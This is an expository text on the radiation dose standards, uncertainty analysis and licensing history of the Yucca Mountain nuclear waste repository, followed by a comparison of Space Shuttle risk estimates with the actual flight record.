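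The EPA's first standard for Yucca Mountain, also issued in 2001, limited the dose to 15 millirem (0.15 mSv) a year for 10,000 years. DOE had to calculate later doses for its environmental impact statement, but no limit applied to them. The EPA stopped at 10,000 years mainly because the uncertainty kept growing.

The National Academies committee had found no scientific basis for that cut-off. It expected that some of the largest doses might come only after several hundred thousand years. It argued that analysts should be able to assess the maximum risk for as long as the geology stayed reasonably stable, which at Yucca Mountain meant about a million years.

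Nevada, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others sued. In July 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 10,000-year period because the law required the EPA to follow the Academy's advice and it had not. The court did not find that 15 millirem was unsafe, or that anyone could reliably calculate doses for a million years.

A cut-off keeps later doses out of the decision without making them any less uncertain, and this favours designs that delay releases. Under the 2001 standard's 10,000-year cut-off, a repository whose containers all failed in the year 15,000 could have passed however high the doses were afterwards.

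The EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the annual limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added an annual limit of 100 millirem (1 mSv) from then until one million years. The NRC adopted both limits in 2009. Switzerland was the only other country with a numerical limit for such a long period.

To justify the higher limit, the EPA tested how quickly uncertainty grows. It took a simplified model of the site and assumed that just enough containers had failed to give a mean dose of 15 millirem in the year 10,000. It then ran the model forward with no further failures. By the time of the peak dose, the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles had grown about a hundredfold. The EPA concluded that calculations for such distant times cannot meaningfully distinguish doses that differ only slightly. It chose 100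 millirem because international guidance recommends that limit for members of the public today.

The Committee to Bridge the Gap's *New Yucca Rule Would Allow Equivalent of 1700 Chest Xrays* (2008), a campaign group's press release, called the new limit a break with decades of EPA policy. It calculated that lifetime exposure at 100 millirem a year would cause one cancer for every 125 people. The EPA's conversion factor, which counts only fatal cancers, gives 0.1 rem a year × 70 years × 0.000575 per rem, or about 1 in 250. The group probably included nonfatal cancers, so the two sides mostly agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed on whether people in the far future should have a weaker limit.

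The EPA's test supports its claim that uncertainty grows, but a regulator could just as well respond to greater uncertainty by demanding a larger safety margin. A better argument for the higher limit is that the mean rises as a skewed distribution gets wider. If doses are lognormal and the median stays the same while the 95th percentile moves from 10 to 100 times the median, the mean rises about 19-fold, from 15 millirem to about 280. A constant limit would therefore have become much harder to meet over time, and raising it to 100 millirem offsets only part of the increase in the mean.

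The end point of one million years is partly a convenience. The main fault near the site moves about 0.02 millimetres a year, which adds up to 20 centimetres in 10,000 years but 20 metres in a million. Movement on that scale can make a model of the present rock unreliable. The EPA also wanted a fixed date to prevent endless argument about when the last container would fail. According to the NRC history, the same reasoning could require a limit for 10 million years at a site that was stable for that long.

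### From the median to the mean

In 2005, the EPA had first proposed that DOE compare the median dose in the later period with a limit of 350 millirem a year. This was the difference between the estimated natural background radiation in Colorado and in Amargosa Valley, the farming community near Yucca Mountain. The EPA later dropped this basis, partly because there was no agreed way to estimate indoor radon in Amargosa Valley, where about 90% of people live in mobile homes.

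The EPA had preferred the median because a few extreme results can dominate the mean, especially if analysts have made pessimistic assumptions where they lack knowledge. But the median does not measure how bad the worst outcomes are.

The final rule requires the mean for the whole million years. The EPA's reason was mainly legal, since the Academy's committee had explicitly recommended the mean. The switch to the mean and the lower dose limit together made the rule much stricter than the 2005 proposal. If doses were lognormally distributed with a 95th percentile 10 times the median, a repository that just met the 2005 proposal would have a mean dose of about 930 millirem, nine times the final limit.

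Helton and Sallaberry (2011), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, call the instruction to use the "arithmetic mean of the projected doses" vague because it does not specify what to average. They interpret it to mean calculating the expected dose in each year for each set of uncertain inputs, then averaging these expected doses over all the sets. The highest point of the resulting curve, called the peak of the mean, must be below the limit for its period.

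### Reasonable expectation

The NRC must have a "reasonable expectation", based on everything in the record, that the repository will comply. A mean below the limit is not enough. The standard does not require proof, which is impossible, but inputs may not be left out just because they are hard to quantify. As Helton and Sallaberry quote the rule, it also allows for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections and focuses on the full range of "defensible and reasonable" input distributions, not only on extreme values.

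The standard allows the NRC to reject an application with a low calculated dose if it does not trust the models. The applicant, in turn, does not have to disprove every imaginable disaster. But the standard has no numerical test of confidence, so two careful reviewers could read the same record and reach different decisions. At WIPP, by contrast, the applicant must show 95% statistical confidence in the mean. The EPA also suggested that the NRC might apply the Yucca Mountain standard differently to the year 900,000 than to the year 9,000.

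### What the rules exclude or fix

DOE could ignore any event with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million per year. WIPP had the same cut-off. Over a million years, however, an event right at the cut-off has a 1% chance of happening. Some commenters wanted the EPA to lower the cut-off to 1 in 10 billion per year, to match the longer period. They argued that including very unlikely events would do no harm, since the calculation weights them by their probability.

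The EPA replied that nobody could estimate yearly probabilities as low as 1 in 10 billion. The rocks at Yucca Mountain are only 10 to 12 million years old, and an event that rare would probably not have happened even once since the Earth formed. This is a good practical argument, but the excluded events could still be harmful. If an event with a 1% chance over the whole period caused a lasting dose of 10,000 millirem a year, it would add almost 100 millirem to the mean yearly dose by the end of the period, nearly the entire limit.

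DOE could also leave out more likely events and processes if they did not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. This test could exclude slow processes that matter later. General corrosion, which thins the whole surface of a container, might do little harm in 10,000 years and then destroy most of the containers in the next 500,000. The EPA therefore required DOE to include general corrosion, along with earthquakes, volcanic activity and climate change. DOE reported that it had checked the other excluded processes and found none that became important later. If DOE had missed one, the rule would not have required DOE to add it to the calculation for the period after 10,000 years.

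For some questions that science cannot answer, the rules simply fix an assumption:

| Question | What DOE must assume | What DOE still treats as uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How will people live? | Someone 18 km away has the habits of today's residents of Amargosa Valley | How radionuclides reach this person, and in what amounts |
| What will the climate be after 10,000 years? | A constant amount of water seeps down through the rock, between 10 and 100 millimetres a year | The amount, but not the timing of wet and dry periods |
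| Will people drill into the repository? | One hole passes through a container, in a separate calculation with the same dose limits | The harm the hole does, but not how often people drill |

The Academy's committee had said that nobody can predict future societies scientifically, so the exposed person's habits had to be set by policy. With those habits fixed, the result is the dose that someone living like today's residents would receive, not a forecast of anyone's actual dose.

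The human intrusion rule has a larger effect. Future drilling causes almost all the calculated releases at WIPP and counts towards the limits there, but at Yucca Mountain it is excluded from the mean dose from the undisturbed repository. The committee wanted the separate calculation to show how well the repository withstands a borehole, without guessing how likely drilling is.

Some commenters objected to assuming a constant climate because a repository might respond more strongly to changing conditions. For example, if the dose rose with the square of the water flow, a flow of 10 millimetres a year for half the time and 90 for the other half would give an average dose 64% higher than a constant flow of 50, and a peak dose more than three times as high. The NRC's range partly covers this, because some runs use a high flow for the whole period. The EPA replied that the effect would depend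 on whether the containers failed in a wet or a dry period, which nobody can predict.

### Risk dilution

The peak of the mean can make a repository look safer when analysts know less about it. Suppose analysts are sure that people near a repository will receive a dose of 1 unit a year for 1,000 years. They do not know when the doses will start, and they consider every date in the next 100,000 years equally likely.

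In any particular year after the first 1,000, there is a 1% chance that the release is under way. The mean dose is therefore 0.01 in every one of those years, although the dose reaches 1 in every possible future. In general:

highest mean dose = dose × duration / range of possible starting dates

| Range of starting dates (years) | Peak of the mean | Mean of the peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
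| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

The last column gives the main alternative measure, which takes the highest dose in each run, whenever it occurs, and averages these peaks.

This fall in the calculated risk as uncertainty grows is called risk dilution. If the dose in the example were 5,000 millirem a year, 50 times the limit, the peak of the mean would be 50 millirem and the repository would pass. If research narrowed the starting date to a 20,000-year period, the peak of the mean would rise to 250 millirem and the repository would fail. Uncertainty about the size of a dose usually has the opposite effect, because a wider distribution around the same median raises the mean. An applicant therefore has a reason to study the size of doses but not their timing.

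*Ramifications of Risk Measures in Implementing Quantitative Performance Assessment* (Mohanty and Codell, 2004) explains that the NRC chose the peak of the mean because it better represents the risk to an individual. A person who lives around the year 50,000 has only a 1% chance of being alive during the release. The mean of the peaks combines doses to people who live thousands of years apart, so it overstates the risk to any one of them.

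This defence works if the analysts' range of dates is justified and the aim is to limit each person's risk. But the analysts in the example also know that about 40 generations will receive the full dose, so a regulator who wants to keep every generation under the limit should use the mean of the peaks. The peak of the mean is also misleading if analysts choose a very wide range because it seems cautious. Mohanty and Codell tested how much such arbitrary choices could lower the calculated risk.

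Rice and Walton (2005), in *Effect of Compliance Period on Performance Assessment Risk Metrics*, used a simple model in which a container fails and groundwater carries its contents to a person. They ran the model 4,000 times for each of 121 combinations of uncertainty and compliance period. Greater uncertainty spread the peaks of the individual runs further apart and lowered the peak of the mean. Every risk measure they tested understated the risk when the compliance period was shorter than the time the system was expected to contain the waste. This supports the longer period at Yucca Mountain, where DOE expected most containers to last far beyond 10,000 years.

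Rice and Walton later found, in *Factors Affecting Risk Predictions* (2008), that the peak of the mean was the least stable and least accurate measure. The mean of the peaks and the total release did better. The EPA limits total release at WIPP, so it doesn't matter there when the waste escapes within the 10,000 years. The peak of the median would not have solved the problem, because it also fell as uncertainty grew. However, the 2005 paper defined the true risk as the peak dose when every input has its mean value. The peak of the mean measures something different, the risk to a person at a given date, so its poor result is partly due to the choice of benchmark.

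The NRC's rule does not specifically correct for risk dilution. The main protection is the requirement for "defensible and reasonable" distributions, which lets reviewers challenge a range of dates that is too wide.

### The NRC's own calculations

The NRC did not want to rely entirely on DOE's models. Its staff and a contractor, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses in San Antonio, built a separate computer program called the Total-system Performance Assessment (TPA) code. *NRC Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses for a Proposed HLW Repository* (Mohanty and McCartin, 2001) describes its structure. A central program samples the uncertain inputs and runs a series of modules. These calculate how much water reaches the tunnels, when the containers fail, how fast the waste dissolves, how groundwater carries it away and what dose people get from using the water. Other modules account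 for earthquakes, fault movements and volcanoes. A later version had 950 inputs and sampled 330 of them.

The table compares peak mean doses, in millirem a year, from two versions of the code. The doses come from *System-Level Repository Sensitivity Analyses, Using TPA Version 3.2 Code* (Codell, Byrne and colleagues, 2001) and *System-Level Performance Assessment of the Proposed Repository at Yucca Mountain* (Mohanty, Codell and colleagues, 2002).

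| Case | Version 3.2 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case, including earthquakes, 10,000 years | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| Basic case, including earthquakes, 100,000 years | 4 | 9 |
| With volcanic activity, 10,000 years | 0.6 | 0.35 |

The staff used the code to find out which uncertainties mattered, and warned that these simplified calculations did not show whether the repository was safe. In version 3.2, the most influential inputs included the share of the repository that water reached, the share of that water that entered the containers, and how strongly the sediments held back technetium and iodine. The number of containers with manufacturing defects mattered in the first 10,000 years, but not over 50,000 years.

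The staff dealt with model uncertainty by running alternative models separately, without assigning them probabilities. They tried different models of how spent fuel dissolves, how water wets it and how the rock holds back plutonium. In version 4.1, the choice of model for fuel dissolution, wetting and transport on colloids could change the results substantially. The standard volcanic model counted only the containers directly in the path of the erupting magma. Alternative models of how magma flows through the tunnels gave risks up to ten times as high. A tenfold increase would raise the volcanic figure to about 3.5 millirem, still below the limit of 15.

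The ranking of inputs also depended on the measure of risk, especially for inputs that affect when releases occur. Mohanty and Codell found that the peak dose in each run often identified influential inputs more clearly than the doses at the time when the mean dose peaked. Risk dilution can therefore affect which questions a regulator studies, as well as the final dose.

By 2003 DOE had made 293 agreements with the NRC to supply more information before applying for a licence. The NRC staff used their calculations to rate the importance of these agreements to risk, with 41 rated high, 92 medium and 160 low. For the period after closure, the high-rated agreements included ones on container corrosion, damage from collapsing tunnels, the movement of radionuclides in groundwater, the probability of an eruption and the spread of contaminated volcanic ash.

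The staff considered more than the code's output when they rated corrosion. In version 4.1, no container failed from corrosion within 10,000 years, so small changes in the corrosion inputs would have had little effect on the dose in that period. The staff still rated corrosion high because a mistake about it could affect many containers at once.

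## The 2008 Yucca Mountain calculation and the NRC staff's review

On 3 June 2008 DOE asked the NRC for permission to build the Yucca Mountain repository. The application described tunnels about 300 metres above the water table, where waste would sit in containers with an outer layer of corrosion-resistant nickel alloy. Titanium covers called drip shields would keep water and falling rock off the containers. DOE used a new performance assessment to show that this design would meet the dose limits for a million years. The EPA did not finalise those limits until October 2008, so DOE based the application on the proposed version.

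### Futures, unknown inputs and a model

Helton and Sallaberry describe the assessment as three parts:

- **A probability space for future events.** A probability space is a set of possibilities together with their probabilities. Each possibility here, written a, is one complete future. It lists how many containers and drip shields fail early because of defects, and when each earthquake or volcanic event happens and how large it is.
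- **A probability space for unknown inputs.** Each possibility, written e, is a list of 392 values, such as corrosion rates and the speed of groundwater.
- **A model.** For a given future and a given list of inputs, it calculates D, the dose in year t to a person living 18 kilometres away.

The list e has two parts. The inputs in e_A affect how likely events are, such as how often magma enters the repository. Those in e_M affect the physical processes. The expected dose, X, averages over all possible futures for one list of inputs:

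X(t | e) = ∫ D(t | a, e_M) × d_A(a | e_A) da

The vertical bar means "given", and d_A is the probability density of each future, so the integral weights the dose in every future by its probability. The mean dose, M, then averages the expected dose over the unknown inputs, whose density is d_E:

M(t) = ∫ X(t | e) × d_E(e) de ≈ [X(t | e₁) + X(t | e₂) + … + X(t | e₃₀₀)] / 300

DOE estimated this average with a Latin hypercube sample of 300 lists of inputs, e₁ to e₃₀₀. The method has the same two loops as the WIPP calculation, but the NRC compares M(t) with a dose limit, while the EPA compares an exceedance curve with two probability limits.

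Suppose the only hazard is magma entering the repository, and each intrusion raises the annual dose by 50 millirem from then on. The analysts consider two frequencies equally likely, 1 in 100 million per year and 1 in 10 million per year. By the year 1,000,000, the expected number of intrusions is 0.01 or 0.1, so the expected dose is 0.5 or 5 millirem a year. Averaging the two gives a mean dose of 2.75 millirem a year.

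Nobody would receive 2.75 millirem. There is about a 95% chance that no intrusion happens and the dose is zero, and about a 5% chance that the dose is 50 millirem or more. The two expected doses differ because the analysts are uncertain about the intrusion frequency, but each one averages out the variation between futures. For the same reason, the spread of DOE's 300 expected-dose curves is narrower than the full range of doses that people might receive.

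### Adding up the scenario classes

The Department of Energy (DOE) screened its list of features, events and processes much as it had at WIPP, then sorted possible futures into four scenario classes. These classes contained seven modelling cases, according to the *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in DOE's application.

| Scenario class | Modelling cases |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed evolution | Corrosion and other gradual processes |
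| Early failure | Defective containers; defective drip shields |
| Volcanic events | Magma flows into the tunnels; an eruption carries waste into the air |
| Earthquakes | Shaking damages the containers; a fault moves through the repository |

DOE calculated an expected dose for each case and added these doses to get the total. This is a shortcut, because one future can include several kinds of event, but it is exact if the dose from two events together is the sum of the doses each would cause alone.

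For example, suppose an earthquake has a 50% chance of occurring and causes a dose of 2 units, and an independent magma intrusion has a 1% chance and causes a dose of 100. Each event has an expected dose of 1, so the sum is 2. The correct expected total depends on the dose when both events occur, which has a 0.5% chance.

| Dose if both events happen | Correct expected dose | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|
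| 102 (the doses add) | 2.00 | None |
| 100 (the intrusion releases everything the earthquake would have released) | 1.99 | Slightly too high |
| 300 (the earthquake makes the intrusion much worse) | 2.99 | One third too low |

The sum is therefore a good approximation when combinations are rare or when one event adds little to the damage from another. It fails when events greatly increase each other's damage. Helton and Sallaberry justify using the sum by citing the trade-off between likely events with small consequences and unlikely events with large ones. DOE separately calculated how combinations of scenario classes would affect the total.

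For the later period, DOE modeled earthquakes and undisturbed evolution together instead of adding their separate results, because the interaction between them was too important to leave out. Strong earthquakes are almost certain over a million years, and they would strike containers that corrosion had already thinned.

The sum also requires the same 300 lists of inputs in every case. Suppose an unknown corrosion rate makes the dose either 0 or 10 in each of two cases. Because the rate is the same in both, the total is either 0 or 20. If the analysts added the dose from a high-rate list in one case to the dose from a low-rate list in the other, they would get some totals of 10. The mean would stay the same, but the spread would be too narrow.

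### Earthquakes from 30 runs per sample

The earthquake case shows how DOE kept the amount of computation manageable. For the first 20,000 years, a future is a list of earthquakes, each with a date, a peak ground velocity (the highest speed the ground reaches) and an area of damage on each container. A hazard curve gives the frequency of each ground velocity, and a probability distribution gives the damage for that velocity.

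The full set of linked models was too slow to run for thousands of futures with each of the 300 lists of inputs. DOE ran it only for single earthquakes at six dates (years 100, 1,000, 3,000, 6,000, 12,000 and 18,000), with five levels of damage at each date. The damaged area ranged from one ten-millionth to one thousandth of a container's 32.6-square-metre surface. This gave 30 runs for each list of inputs, or 9,000 in total.

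The computer estimated the dose in other futures by interpolating between these runs and adding the doses from successive earthquakes. Part of the grid for one list of inputs might look like this, with made-up doses in millirem for the year 10,000.

| Year of the earthquake | 0.001% of the surface damaged | 0.01% of the surface damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 6,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

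In one possible future, an earthquake in the year 4,500 damages 0.01% of the surface, and another in the year 6,000 damages 0.001%. The date of the first is halfway between the two rows, so its dose is 0.25 millirem. The second adds 0.02 millirem, for a total of 0.27. This calculation takes almost no computing time, so the analysts could draw thousands of random futures and plot an exceedance curve for each list of inputs. They calculated the expected dose by numerical integration, which was faster than using random futures.

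The method assumes that the dose changes smoothly between grid points and that one earthquake does not alter the effect of the next. Both assumptions are reasonable when earthquakes cause only small cracks, which release little of the waste inside. They would be poor if a first earthquake broke the drip shields and exposed the containers to a second. DOE checked the interpolation by adding more dates and damage levels to the grid.

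The shortcut does not work for the million-year calculation, because corrosion changes how much damage an earthquake does. DOE instead ran the models through complete random futures, normally 30 for each set of inputs, and repeated the calculation with 90 as a check. An event with a 1% chance of occurring in each future would be missing from all 30 about 74% of the time. That makes individual expected-dose curves jagged, but it matters less for the mean, which is taken over 9,000 futures.

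### Doses far below the limits

The highest mean doses were about one sixtieth of the limit in the first 10,000 years and one fiftieth afterwards.

| Period | Highest mean dose (millirem a year) | Limit (millirem a year) |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 0.24 | 15 |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 years | 2.0 | 100 |

For the later period, the median of the expected doses was about 1 millirem, half the mean. If the distribution were lognormal, that ratio would put the 95th percentile at about 7 millirem. DOE would have had to understate the mean fiftyfold for the repository to exceed the dose limit, although risk dilution helps keep the peak of the mean low.

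Earthquake shaking contributed most to the mean dose in the first 10,000 years, mainly by starting cracks in containers of defence waste. Radionuclides that dissolve easily, especially technetium-99, could then escape. Over a million years, shaking and magma intrusion together accounted for most of the mean dose. The total therefore depended heavily on how often these events happen, which DOE had estimated partly through expert elicitation.

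DOE expected much less trouble from an undisturbed repository. An earlier draft of the NRC staff's safety report lists what DOE calculated for each barrier:

- Less than 0.01% of the waste would be exposed to seeping water in the first 10,000 years.
- Most containers would stay intact for about 200,000 years if no large earthquake or volcanic event damaged them.
- The engineered barriers would release less than 0.003% of the radioactive inventory by the year 10,000 and no more than 7% by the year 1,000,000.
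- The rock below would hold back up to 99% of the radionuclides that dissolve poorly and stick to it, but would not slow those that dissolve easily and do not stick.

The containers matter so much because, if they fail early, the rock provides little protection against technetium, however well it retains plutonium.

DOE repeated the calculation with three separate samples of 300 lists of inputs and compared the results. It also tried 1,000 lists for undisturbed evolution. It built a simplified model of the repository and compared its doses with those from the full model. It also compared its failure probabilities for containers and drip shields with those from a separate assessment by EPRI, the utilities' research institute. None of these checks can rule out a mistaken idea about corrosion that all the modellers share.

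### Which unknown inputs mattered

DOE used sensitivity analysis to identify which of the 392 inputs caused the spread among the 300 expected doses. Ordinary regression fits a straight line, but doses can vary by orders of magnitude and rarely follow one. The analysts therefore replaced each value with its rank, from 1 to 300, which brings any relationship that always rises or always falls much closer to a straight line.

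Stepwise rank regression starts with the input that best predicts the rank of the dose. It then repeatedly adds whichever input most improves the prediction, until no other input helps noticeably. After each step it calculates R², the share of the variance in the dose ranks that the chosen inputs account for.

The partial rank correlation coefficient answers a different question. It measures how closely the dose follows one input after the analysts remove the effects of all the others. For inputs that are uncorrelated with each other, it has a simple form:

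partial correlation of input j = rⱼ / √(1 − sum of r² for the other inputs)

Here rⱼ is the ordinary rank correlation between input j and the dose. Suppose three uncorrelated inputs affect the dose as follows.

| Input | Rank correlation with dose | Share of variance (r²) | Partial rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater speed | 0.7 | 49% | 0.94 |
| Corrosion rate | 0.6 | 36% | 0.93 |
| Solubility | 0.3 | 9% | 0.77 |

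The partial correlation for solubility is about four fifths of that for groundwater speed, although solubility explains less than a fifth as much of the variance in dose. The partial correlation shows that dose follows solubility closely when the other two variables are held constant. A regulator deciding which research would most narrow the range of doses should use the regression instead of the partial correlations.

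In the earthquake case, the most influential input was the stress at which cracks start to form in the containers' nickel alloy. A lower threshold lets weaker earthquakes start cracks. This input and the frequency of magma intrusion were the leading sources of uncertainty in the total dose. Helton and Sallaberry also pick out other inputs, including groundwater speed, the effect of temperature on corrosion and the dose people receive from a given amount of technetium in their water.

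Both methods can miss an input whose effect first rises and then falls, because its overall correlation can be close to zero. They also cannot rank anything that DOE fixed or left out. If DOE made a conservative assumption about one process and wrongly excluded another, neither would appear among the 392 inputs. A short list of influential inputs therefore helps explain the uncertainty in the calculation but doesn't cover everything that could make it wrong.

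### How the NRC staff reviewed it

The NRC accepted the application for review in September 2008. Its staff followed the agency's 2003 *Yucca Mountain Review Plan*. Much of the plan concerns "abstractions", the simplified component models that DOE linked together. One abstraction, for example, calculates the damaged area of a container from the speed of the ground during an earthquake, instead of simulating the impact in detail.

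For each abstraction, the reviewers asked whether DOE had enough data and whether its input distributions reflected the gaps in the data. They also asked whether DOE had considered alternative models that fit the evidence, and whether independent support for the results existed, such as an experiment, a more detailed model or a natural analogue. The reviewers could use the answers to identify where DOE was extrapolating beyond its experiments.

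To review the screening, the staff looked for future conditions that DOE had overlooked and that could make the repository significantly safer or more dangerous. They relied on their own earlier performance assessments, detailed models, experiments and studies of natural analogues. This tested the screening better than checking DOE's reasons one by one, because it could reveal conditions missing from DOE's list. However, the NRC's specialists and DOE's had discussed the same site for two decades and probably overlooked some of the same things.

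The review plan allowed conservative assumptions if they had a technical basis and did not understate the overall risk. One of the largest was DOE's assumption that any magma intrusion would destroy the protection provided by every container and drip shield in the repository. This made it unnecessary to choose between the NRC's own alternative models of how magma spreads through the tunnels, which had differed by up to a factor of ten.

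By overstating the damage from a small intrusion, DOE also made magma look more important relative to corrosion and moved the frequency of intrusion up the sensitivity rankings.

### What the staff concluded in 2014

Politics interrupted the review. In March 2010 DOE, under the Obama administration, moved to withdraw the application. An NRC licensing board refused to allow the withdrawal, and in September 2011 the commissioners split evenly on whether to overturn that decision. Because money was running out, they told the board to wind up its work, and it suspended the hearing. The staff published what it had learned about the period after the repository's closure in the NRC's *Technical Evaluation Report* (2011), but did not decide whether the repository complied with the rules.

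Washington State, South Carolina and others sued. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to continue its review for as long as it had money, and the commissioners told the staff to finish the safety report. Volume 3 of the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014) covers the period after the repository closes. In it, the staff found "with reasonable expectation" that DOE had shown compliance. They concluded that the repository had multiple barriers and met the limits for individual doses, human intrusion and groundwater.

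The staff's finding did not grant a licence. The NRC noted in its announcement that hearings and a review by the commissioners still had to follow. The staff is also a party in NRC hearings, and nobody has yet cross-examined the specialists behind Volume 3 or DOE's assessment.

According to Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report*, the staff published the last two of the report's five volumes in January 2015 and recommended against authorising construction for the time being. DOE did not control all the land or hold the water rights it needed, and the environmental impact statement lacked a supplement on groundwater. The NRC published that supplement in May 2016, but the land and water problems remain. The recommendation does not contradict Volume 3, because neither problem concerns the dose calculation.

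### Nevada's contentions

The parties to the hearing raised about 300 contentions, or specific objections to the application, most of which came from Nevada. Some concern the law and others the assessment.

One of the most important is about the drip shields. DOE planned to install more than 11,000 of them just before closing the repository, about a century after the first waste arrived. Nevada argues that DOE should not take credit for equipment that a future government may never pay for. The NRC would have to approve closure separately and could refuse if the shields were missing. But the waste would already be underground by then, and the NRC could not make Congress buy the shields.

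The calculation cannot settle this dispute, because DOE treated the installation as certain. If there were a 10% chance that nobody would install the shields, and the peak dose without them were 1,000 millirem a year, this possibility would add 100 millirem a year to the mean, which is the entire later limit. As this hypothetical example illustrates, an assumption about what institutions will do can matter more than the inputs that DOE sampled.

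Nevada also disputes DOE's treatment of corrosion. Dust on a hot container can absorb moisture and form a film of concentrated salt water, which might eat through the metal in small spots. DOE excluded this process because it calculated that there would be too little liquid to sustain it, and the NRC staff accepted the exclusion. Nevada's objection is worth considering because thousands of containers would have similar dust and temperatures, so an error could affect many of them at once.

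In 2022 Nevada asked the NRC to lift the suspension so that the state could file three motions, which it thought could defeat the application. The motions concern human-caused climate change, control of the land and crashes by military aircraft.

**Climate change.** DOE based its climate projection for the first 10,000 years on past natural cycles. It assumed that the present climate would last 600 years and that a cooler, wetter one would start after 2,000. Nevada objects that this leaves out human-caused warming. The objection to the method is reasonable, but the effect of warming on the dose is uncertain, because warming could delay the wet period or bring heavier storms. Even if warming doubled the flow of water and the dose rose with the square of the flow, the highest mean dose in this period would be about 1 millirem, against a limit of 15. After 10,000 years, the NRC's rule fixes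 the range of water flow, so the objection matters much less.

Nevada argues that DOE cannot receive a construction authorisation without control of the site. The NRC staff confirmed in their report that DOE lacks this control. Congress could solve the problem by transferring the land, so the objection is not about long-term safety.

The site borders a military training range, and an aircraft crash could damage the surface buildings where workers would handle the waste. The risk would therefore apply while the repository operates, not during the million years after closure. The estimated crash risk depends partly on how much DOE can restrict flights.

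Nevada said the three issues were simple and the facts uncontested. The NRC staff disagreed, as did South Carolina, Nye County (where the site is), the Nuclear Energy Institute (an industry group) and the national association of utility regulators. They argued that some facts were in dispute and that the parties might need to gather more evidence. Washington State, which stores large amounts of defence waste, said no orderly hearing was possible until Congress funded one. DOE did not respond.

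### A suspended application in 2026

All five commissioners rejected Nevada's request on 6 March 2025, according to the transcript in the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2025). Their main reasons were money and fairness. Nevada had estimated that 1,000 hours of work on its motions would cost about $290,000, but by 2025 less than $213,000 was left, enough for about 730 hours at the same rate. The commissioners also wrote in their order that hearing only Nevada's motions would be unfair to parties whose own requests were on hold. Under NRC rules, such motions cannot decide whether DOE may build, so a full hearing would still be necessary.

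A hearing would also need a new document system, because the NRC shut down the shared electronic library of evidence in 2011. The parties were still exchanging documents and questioning witnesses at the time.

The application was still suspended in late 2026. A September House committee memo, reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), reported that DOE had done nothing to resume licensing and that Congress had not funded the process. By then, American power reactors had produced more than 99,000 tons of spent fuel, which their owners stored at 75 sites.

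The Trump administration is considering sites other than Yucca Mountain. In January 2026 DOE invited states to host "Innovation Campuses", which could make, reprocess and dispose of nuclear fuel. In July it chose five candidates (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho signed agreements to keep exploring the campuses, and West Virginia followed in September. None has agreed to accept a repository. The White House also wants Congress to let DOE work with willing states, according to a document obtained by Northey and Camacho (2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*).

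Nevada's Democrats want to rule the site out for good. The state's two senators announced a bill to do so in August (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*). In October, *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes* (Boger, 2026) covered the wider effort by the state's Democrats in Congress. Until Congress changes the law, Yucca Mountain remains the only site it has designated for the country's spent fuel.

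## Risk estimates compared with accidents, from Challenger to Fukushima

Serious accidents have made it possible to compare risk estimates with experience for the Space Shuttle and nuclear power reactors, but nobody will be able to compare the doses calculated for Yucca Mountain with the real ones. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, and Columbia during its return to Earth in February 2003.

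### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

Before the Challenger accident, people at NASA disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of losing a Shuttle. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000, according to *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

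The range safety officer had studied the record of solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's two boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew. In a 1985 document for the safety analysis of plutonium power sources on planetary missions, they wrote that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Using 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100 for the chance of a launch accident would have made the estimated risk from the plutonium 1,000 times smaller.

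*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects the results of several formal analyses. The table adds the number of losses each result implies for 135 flights.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
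| Engineers, before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| First limited PRA | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
| Second limited PRA (1998) | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| Full PRA | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

The chance of two or more losses in 135 shuttle flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been. However, there were too few flights to determine which of the PRAs was most accurate. Two losses in 135 flights give a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 for the risk per flight, which includes all the PRA estimates.

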